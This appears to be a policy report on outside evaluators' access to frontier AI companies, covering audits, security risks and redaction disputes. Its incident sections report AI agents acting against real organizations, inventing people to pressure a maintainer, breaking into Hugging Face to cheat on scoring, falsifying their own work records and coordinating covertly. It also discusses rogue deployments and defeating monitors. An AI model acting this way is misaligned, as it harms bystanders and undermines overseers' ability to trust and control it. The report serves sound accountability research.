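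*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar argument about Anthropic's partnership with the evaluator METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has about 35, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of those 35 evaluate models. Gyges adds that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers.

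METR's funding rules address part of this criticism. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But the companies do give it large amounts of free computing, in the form of tokens they would otherwise sell. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are hard to distinguish from payment, but is confident that METR would never resell them. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR back through the research organization RAND to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges concedes that nobody can show the charity intended the money for METR.

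Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR can plausibly meet the financial requirement, but its work inside Anthropic will depend on the company's permission as long as access is voluntary.

### Deep access with an auditor's independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to meet both sides' concerns. Its coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched a nonprofit called AVERI the month the paper came out, on the principle that AI companies should not be allowed to "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it.

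Brundage and colleagues agree with developers that much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They conclude that publishing more of it would not be enough, and that auditors need to see it and report on it. Depending on the audit, an auditor might examine a model's internals, training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could analyze it and pass on only a summary.

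Several of the proposed safeguards would limit the powers that critics want to take from developers. Auditors would set their own measures of safety instead of only confirming the developer's chosen tests. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between the industry and an audit firm, which would make a job offer during an audit less tempting. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, but the full version would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

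They also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. A developer could still hire the evaluator that estimated the risk at 2 percent, but this body could check whether the method justified that estimate and withdraw the evaluator's accreditation if it did not.

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve. AAL-1 matches current best practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. For now, audits could expose careless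 or unsupported claims, but they could not rule out that a determined developer had deceived its auditor.

Another unsolved problem is how to pay auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on this. They also expect insurers and government buyers to encourage companies to accept audits. The Illinois law, which AVERI endorsed, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

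### Equal access for outsiders

Outsiders also want deep access to use the best models in their own work. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, calls for outside safety researchers and auditors to have the same models as a developer's employees. Outsiders can fall behind when a company keeps its best model private or releases it months late. Safeguards, prices, limits on use and restrictions on fine-tuning can also widen the gap.

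A fixed delay does more damage if AI progress speeds up. Let U(T) be how many times faster the best internal model makes research at time T, and let δ be the delay before outsiders get that model. The insiders' advantage is then:

U(T) / U(T − δ)

If U grows at a steady exponential rate, this ratio stays the same, but the author uses a forecast in which growth accelerates. In this forecast, insiders in February 2029 work 84 times faster than they would without AI, and outsiders three months behind work 9 times faster, a roughly ninefold advantage for insiders. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, and the advantage is about twentyfold, although the delay is still three months. These numbers are for software research, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less.

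The proposal conflicts less with trusted partnerships than it may seem to. It excludes the general public and competing developers, and largely excludes governments. The author accepts that giving access to three to five organizations might bring most of the benefit, and a developer could vet that many and still limit access to partners it trusts. One commenter added that researchers need different access to study a model, such as fine-tuning and a view of its internals, than to speed up their research with it.

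The same commenter challenged the premise that safe access depends on trusting a small number of people. AI companies will increasingly want systems that stay secure even if an adversary gains an employee's access, since they cannot be sure of every employee. Once they have built such systems, admitting outsiders should be easier. The commenter thought a company could admit one outsider for every five employees with access without adding much risk.

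The discussion below the post also suggests that an evaluator may hold back to protect its relationship with a developer, even when its contract would let it speak. One participant thought METR had good reason not to disclose special access, because disclosure would lead other organizations to pester developers for the same access, and evaluators relied on developers' goodwill. Another objected that this amounted to making the companies' arguments for them. A METR employee said the organization was "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and could ask for more than it did, but did not think this was currently holding its work back. These are individuals' remarks, however, and METR has publicly disclosed some special access, including to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions.

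### The facts in dispute

Both sides agree that developers have some legitimate secrets and that evaluators need to see some of them. Much of their disagreement is over four factual questions.

| Question | What supporters of trusted partnerships expect | What their critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk does wider access add? | Each new recipient adds a real chance of theft or misuse, which nobody could reverse | Good controls can keep the added risk small, especially if the weights stay on the developer's servers |
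| Do trusted partners publish bad news? | Their mission and reputation give them enough reason to | The hope of future access leads them to choose safer questions and softer wording |
| Can law or technology replace trust? | Not for candor from staff, and not yet for the most sensitive material | Legal rights of access, accredited auditors and secure facilities could replace much of it |
| What can other channels see? | Disclosure laws, whistleblowers and public testing can provide adversarial accountability | These channels miss much of what only company records and unreleased models can show |

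If partners reliably publish bad news, wider access would add less to accountability, even if it were safe. If they do not, supporters of trusted partnerships must rely on the other channels to reveal what the partners leave out. If those channels cannot reveal enough about a company, the public will have to accept some of the risk of wider access or go without the facts, unless law or technology can make that access safe.

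## How much wider access would add to security and misuse risk

How much risk wider access would add depends on what people can already do without it. Anyone with an account can try to talk a released model out of its safeguards, so an evaluator who does the same adds almost no risk. Thieves can also already attack the developer directly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the leading AI companies, judged their defenses roughly good enough to disrupt criminal groups and malicious insiders, but not nation-states. An outsider who holds a copy of the weights gives a hostile state a second and probably easier target, unlike one who only sends questions to the developer's servers.

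### The RUSI ratings

Hurel and colleagues' RUSI paper of May 2026 is the most detailed attempt to rate these risks by kind of access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including engineers, evaluators and security specialists from government, civil society and AI companies. Google supported the project and has an interest in its findings, since it would have to admit evaluators itself, but the paper argues against a blanket restriction on access.

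The experts considered seven categories of risk: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from stolen know-how, tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They also rated weaponization, meaning real-world harm that someone causes with the model. Hurel and colleagues list six types of access in their summary but split them into eight rows in the full matrix, five of which cover most of what evaluators ask for.

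| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Bypassing safeguards | Theft, weaponization, stolen credentials, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals, such as weights and activations | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypassing safeguards, weaponization, stolen credentials | None |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponization, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
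| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Tampering, weaponization, stolen credentials | Bypassing safeguards |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, tampering, weaponization, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypassing safeguards |

These ratings are expert judgments about how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker. "High" means that the access is a primary means of attack and that the attack would be much harder without it, so access can be rated high even if no one has ever misused it. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples come from settings other than third-party evaluation. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, contains a similar matrix, also built from working groups, a survey and interviews.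 Neither project measured how often evaluators suffer breaches.

The ratings also include risk that already exists through public access. Querying gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards, but millions of people can already query a released model. The rating matters mainly for unreleased models and helpful-only versions, which have no refusals to bypass.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. The potential harm depends on which copy the evaluator changes. An evaluator who can alter the public version could plant a hidden backdoor that affects every user. If the evaluator instead fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, the changes never reach other users. Few evaluations require altering the public version, so a developer can allow fine-tuning and still avoid most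 of the risk.

### Theft of weights

The best-known leak of weights by outside researchers happened in 2023. Meta sent its model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it had approved, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approval involved some vetting but required much less trust than a long partnership does.

A simple calculation shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance of a compromise each year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one compromise among *n* recipients is:

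1 − 0.99ⁿ

The 1 percent figure is only illustrative. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data on real incidents, which would allow a proper estimate. The table also shows the result if better security cut each recipient's risk by 90 percent.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one compromise, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

One stolen copy of the weights is enough to do the damage, so the risk should be measured as the chance that at least one organization is compromised. If each organization had a 1 percent chance of being compromised, giving copies to 200 would be reckless, and giving them to 50 would be hard to defend.

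But most evaluators do not need a copy of the weights. Suppose only 5 of the 200 recipients hold the weights and the other 195 run their experiments on the developer's servers. The chance of a compromise somewhere is still 87 percent, but the chance that a thief takes the weights from a recipient's computer falls to 5 percent. The other 195 add to this risk only if an attacker can use a stolen account to break into the servers and copy the weights. If that worked for one in every 100 compromised accounts, the total chance of losing the weights would be 6.7 percent, and if it worked for one in ten, about 22 percent. The security of the servers therefore matters more than whether there are 50 or 200 users.

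Real compromises would not be independent either. If all 200 recipients relied on one contractor, and only that contractor could be breached, the chance of a breach in a year would be 1 percent, compared with 87 percent if compromises were independent, but a single breach would expose all 200 accounts. A developer that gives every partner access through the same contractor might therefore have fewer but much worse incidents.

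Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models through automated queries. The allegation concerned the ordinary service OpenAI sells to customers, so giving fewer evaluators deep access would not have prevented such copying.

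### Misuse of restricted models

A person can misuse a dangerous model without having its weights. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic instead gave it to more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, to find and fix flaws in important software. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, said this program managed the risk of misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments.

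Fortune (2026) reported that a few users in a private Discord chat gained access to a restricted Anthropic model on the day the company announced the program. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg, which broke the story two weeks later, cited a source who said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The group thus gained access through a trusted partner, and there was no sign that it had copied the model's weights.

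If each of 40 recipients had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be 33 percent. In this case, it took less than a day. One case is weak evidence of the true rate, but it suggests that 40 may be the wrong number to use. The 40 companies had joined to repair software, whereas the contractor was there to evaluate models. A developer that counts only the organizations on its official list may leave out vendors whose staff can also reach the model.

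METR's two security incidents in 2026 exposed less. METR (2026) says it sorts its data into four levels: published material, access to public models, access to private models or to models without safeguards, and highly sensitive business information. In March, a researcher who had no access to the two most sensitive levels put an app on a personal cloud server. An error in the code silently disabled the login. An attacker found the app and got an AI agent running in it to reveal its access key simply by asking. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 of usage on public models.

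METR did not notice sooner partly because it often runs very large experiments itself. The developer had also given it free usage, so METR received no bill that might have revealed the problem, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

The second incident came closer to sensitive material. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR's public website had a flaw that could have let someone read a database of unpublished test data. The database should have contained only data from public models, but it included some outputs from private ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had briefly probed that part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

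METR is about as trusted as an outside evaluator can be. In February, METR (2026) described a security program with outside experts, periodic reviews of who had access, and tests and audits at least once a year. The program did not stop either incident. But METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary access limited the damage in March, since the stolen key gave access only to what a paying customer could use. That separation partly failed in the May incident because someone had put sensitive outputs in the wrong database.

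A stolen key is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cancel the key. If each of 200 recipients has a 1 percent chance of being compromised each year, the developer should expect two compromises annually. If each lasted three weeks, as the one at METR did, intruders would have six weeks of unauthorized use in total. They could do a lot of harm in that time with a model that finds security flaws, but spending alerts could shorten their access to days.

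Evaluators can also help attackers by publishing what they find, such as a reliable way around a safeguard. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay reduces the risk from honest evaluators, with little downside as long as it has a deadline.

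### When the model causes the incident

In July 2026, two trusted evaluators found that models they were testing had acted against real people or organizations, with no intruder involved. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had switched on internet access so the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which it could do as a "trusted testing partner". According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

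In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI noticed the activity three days after it began, contained it within about an hour, and found no evidence of real-world harm. It said it could not tell how likely such behavior was under other conditions.

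Irregular, a commercial cybersecurity evaluator, told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and OpenAI said its model broke into the real one. BTW Media reported that Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of three organizations during exercises in which Anthropic set the targets and Irregular ran the environment. Two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic told them. According to CyberScoop, Irregular said it had made internet access available "unintentionally".

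In both cases the exposure came through a trusted partner and affected bystanders. The developers' weights and trade secrets did not leak. The RUSI ratings leave a gap here because Hurel and colleagues concentrated on attackers and human error and mostly set aside models that misbehave on their own. Fine-tuning and queries look fairly safe if the only worry is theft, but less so if the evaluator is running a capable agent with its filters off and an open internet connection.

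Three days after announcing its review of third-party testing, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to give testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. It was also pausing its own work on a forthcoming model, Astra, wherever that work did not yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI had good reason to apply stricter controls to its own staff, since its models had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing. No outside evaluator was involved in that testing, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the incident.

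### Trade secrets

Trade secrets include how a company trained its model, what data it used and how it arranged its computers. A rival who learns them may save months of failed experiments without seeing the weights. METR puts such information in its most sensitive category, above access to models without safeguards. In the RUSI ratings, the risk of helping someone reconstruct a model's abilities is high for access to training data and low for querying.

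The known leaks came mostly from people who were not evaluators. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the data centers where Google trains its models. In another case that Hurel and colleagues cite, a contractor working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. They mention no evidence that anyone misused it, and they give no example of an evaluator who carried one developer's methods to another. Such a leak would be hard to detect, though, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

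Know-how can move between companies without anyone copying a file. Suppose an evaluator working at one developer learns that an expensive training method failed. Later, an engineer at a second developer describes a plan to try the same method and asks whether the evaluator sees any problems. Even a pause before answering could lead the engineer to drop the plan, saving the second company several million dollars. The evaluator may not have meant to reveal anything, and no log would record the disclosure.

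Bringing evaluators into the developer's offices increases this risk but makes theft less likely. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, expect on-site evaluators to see more sensitive information than remote ones, some of it by accident. But on-site work allows stronger physical security, because the developer can supervise the evaluators and limit what they take away. Charnock and colleagues also suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, vetting them, and requiring a waiting period before they take certain other jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes both a secure on-site environment and such waiting periods.

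Protecting know-how depends more on trust than protecting weights does, because no technical control can make people forget what they have learned. But this doesn't mean the list of partners should be very short. In early 2026, METR had access to the internal models of four competing developers, so one small organization could learn something from each of them. If developers used more evaluators and each worked with only one company at a time, less know-how would pass between rivals, though each evaluator would depend more on its only client's goodwill. Developers worried about leaks to competitors may therefore have a reason to widen the pool, even though each new evaluator is another potential source of leaks.

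### Vetting and controls

The incidents at Anthropic's contractor, METR, AISI and Irregular all happened at organizations that developers had chosen to trust. Critics of trusted partnerships can cite this to argue that security controls matter more than familiarity with a partner. The incidents show that vetting is not enough, but they don't show that it is useless, because developers give deep access to hardly any unvetted organizations. If every driver on a road has a license, every accident will involve a licensed driver, whether or not licenses make people safer. A fair test would compare vetted and unvetted evaluators with similar access, and no such comparison exists for closed models.

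In the Mythos case, someone with valid credentials apparently helped others get in. Better vetting might have excluded that person, but tying the credentials to one device, or sending an alert when several people used the same account, might also have worked. The other incidents came from mistakes that a long relationship with the developer would not have corrected: a broken login, outputs in the wrong database, a network connection that Irregular thought was closed, and one that AISI deliberately left open but didn't monitor closely enough.

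Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, and computing environments that do not let users export the weights. They make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, so much of the protection would be the same whether or not the developer had worked with the evaluator before. They recommend combining these controls with vetting, which includes screening evaluators' staff and checking an organization's security before it receives access.

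The earlier calculation shows how much the controls could reduce the risk. Fifty recipients with a 0.1 percent risk each have about the same chance of at least one compromise, 5 percent, as five recipients with a 1 percent risk each. A developer that could cut the risk per recipient to a tenth could therefore admit ten times as many evaluators without increasing the total risk. A supporter of trusted partnerships could reply that newcomers would start with a higher risk. Five established partners at 1 percent and ten newcomers at 3 percent would together have about a 30 percent chance of at least one compromise. That is a good reason to inspect a newcomer's security before granting access. An inspection takes much less time than building a partnership, and someone other than the developer can do it.

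A short list of trusted partners is easiest to defend for tests of capable agents without safeguards. AISI has its own security team, yet its agents acted against real people for three days before anyone noticed. A university group with two part-time administrators would probably have taken longer to notice. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and it says good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits. Until other testers have similar protection, it makes sense to keep them from running these tests on their own computers. Even for these tests, a developer should choose testers by their ability to contain the model, and how long it has known them is a poor guide to that. Recording a model's activations while it answers harmless questions on the developer's servers requires far less protection,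 and the July incidents are no reason to refuse access to researchers who want to do this.

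## What trusted evaluators of AI companies have seen and published

Trusted evaluators publish unwelcome findings about AI companies. METR has the longest record of doing so, and it usually explains in its reports what the company let it see, what the company could remove, and, in general terms, what is missing. Readers can therefore check much of the record themselves, but only for projects that ended in a report.

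### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and gave METR drafts of the report to review.

Anthropic gave METR far more information than it gave the public. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the complete risk report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, samples from its tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR also interviewed key employees. Among other things, it asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report or the work it relied on.

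METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory reason toward harmful goals without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, but warned that some of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's behavior and the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident.

Anthropic decided what to cut from its report and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts, which METR judged reasonable. The cuts included two things that mattered to METR's conclusions, an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. After METR raised the issue, Anthropic told readers that METR had seen this information, but kept the content private. Readers can also see a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but METR could not publish Anthropic's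 answers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment of them.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the published issues were new, and Anthropic had corrected its report in response to others. Supporters of trusted partnerships hope that evaluators will find weaknesses and companies will fix them, as happened here. But readers of Anthropic's final report cannot tell how weak its first draft was.

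By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. When METR reviewed a section of the February 2026 report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between mid-February and mid-March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared private information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

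METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that resistance to increase substantially within months. The findings were unwelcome news for all four companies because they concerned agents the companies were already using.

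The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But they could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

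METR also let any company leave the project silently before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, learned from its private report that its monitoring was poor, and withdrawn, the public report could have looked exactly the same. METR described no such withdrawal, but readers would have had no way to learn of one.

METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project's design and some of its decisions, including how often it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety. The public could lose more from the missing comparisons than from the omitted claims. For example, if three companies monitored nearly all their agents and a fourth monitored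 only half, a regulator would most want to know the fourth company's name.

METR's tests of monitoring systems were more narrowly technical. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, a project proposed by an Anthropic employee. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reported finding new vulnerabilities in both exercises. The companies had good reason to welcome these findings, because the companies could fix the flaws before an AI agent exploited them.

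### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a harder subject for evaluators because OpenAI's own agents had harmed another company. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they accepted.

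OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records it examined.

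OpenAI limited the investigators to studying what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together between June 26 and July 13. This scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had disclosed elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The investigators could therefore explain the attack in detail, but could not say whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its repairs would work.

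OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The public version also left out some figures. METR said that, apart from the removals it pointed out, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

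After receiving OpenAI's comments, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its report. METR said its decisions during drafting and redaction were also affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It stood by its substantive claims. This is direct evidence that the hope of future access can influence how an evaluator writes, at least on matters of presentation.

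The relationship also improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the team back after METR raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had put together the data. When METR noted in its second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided more complete records and arranged a third visit. During that visit, the investigators learned that they had misunderstood a name the agents often used, a mistake that an outsider working only from leaked files might have published.

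OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so the two reports corroborate each other less than their simultaneous release might suggest.

Apollo Research's work with OpenAI has also produced unflattering results. Apollo described a joint finding that, as a model goes through more reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others), it can increasingly favor whatever it expects a grader to prefer. It may do so even when this conflicts with the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo's *Scheming research* also lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier checkpoints of the model for deception and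 sabotage.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies called for slowing the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as a first step. Apollo Research says the companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. It wrote that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, so employee-like access would be a large change. OpenAI, however, says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

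Amodei proposed that evaluators be permanently present inside companies, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). He also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman similarly pledged employee-level access on September 12. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles that promised evaluators editorial independence but also called for protecting confidential information and intellectual property.

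Anthropic acted first, naming Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator in September. In October, it let the six METR employees into its offices, with access meant to resemble an employee's. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment of the company's AI research show how much depends on the wording of Amodei's pledge, since an evaluator can be free to publish its key findings but not the evidence for them.

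### Negotiations over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile been less generous in private negotiations than in their public statements. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. The companies were discussing having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

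Until at least October 5, both companies wanted strict control over publication, the sources said. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The companies' positions were changing while Reuters was reporting on them, so their early demands are poor evidence of the terms they finally agreed to.

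Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. Yet Anthropic kept its veto over the review that METR published on October 20, even though METR was not new to the company.

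OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. OpenAI was claiming less control than in its 2025 terms, which gave it a right of approval.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. In an example from Anthropic's 2025 report, the increase in computing power behind Opus 4 would have interested a competitor, but METR needed the figure to judge how capable the model might be. In such cases, redacting the trade secret also removes the evidence. At most, the evaluator can tell readers that it saw the figure and took it into account.

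Both companies were also considering stock market listings that could value them at more than a trillion dollars. This gave them another reason to protect their secrets, and it could also make them more worried about bad publicity. If a company can remove material to protect its secrets, outsiders need some way to check that it is not removing material to avoid bad publicity.

### OpenAI's agreements in November

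On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements met its commitments under the voluntary White House accord on outside auditors. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

The agreements differ. Apollo's team can examine selected models and checkpoints, along with relevant training data, records and monitoring systems. METR will look for misaligned behavior in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can study checkpoints, records of the model's behavior and alerts from monitors. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

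Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception and manipulation. From early December, it will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many records of earlier training and tests. The comparison below leaves out Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | Pledges in September | Terms in November |
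|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment | Apollo: material relevant to four claims. METR: one training run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected tests |
| Duration | Permanent presence, in Amodei's proposal | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Redaction | Key findings free of editorial control (Amodei); editorial independence, with confidential information protected (OpenAI) | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, including evidence. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
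| Statements by staff | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing information from them |

The scope of METR's access falls furthest short of what OpenAI promised. METR has to stay within one training run, while an employee who works on safety can follow a problem from one project to the next. OpenAI's terms on redaction are closer to its promise, because its September principles already made an exception for confidential information.

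The rule on staff statements could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning during training. If the warning was never written down, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned an ignored warning.

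There are reasonable arguments for such a rule. Engineers make mistakes, and a formal answer from the company is more reliable than a casual remark. Staff may also speak more freely if their words cannot go directly into a public report. But the rule protects the company most when only its staff know a fact, and evaluators went inside the company partly to learn such facts.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. According to Redwood Research, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity in the Hugging Face incident, and METR's report described the role of an unreleased internal model. The terms Transluce accepted would probably have kept most of that investigation from the public. OpenAI allowed evaluators to publish less about internal models in November than it had in August.

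### Criticism of the terms, and the case for them

Mowshowitz argued that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment and look like a retreat from it. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. The independence of Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor, is open to question. Mowshowitz cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had recently considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good on its own. He took the refusal as evidence about Goodfire's motives.

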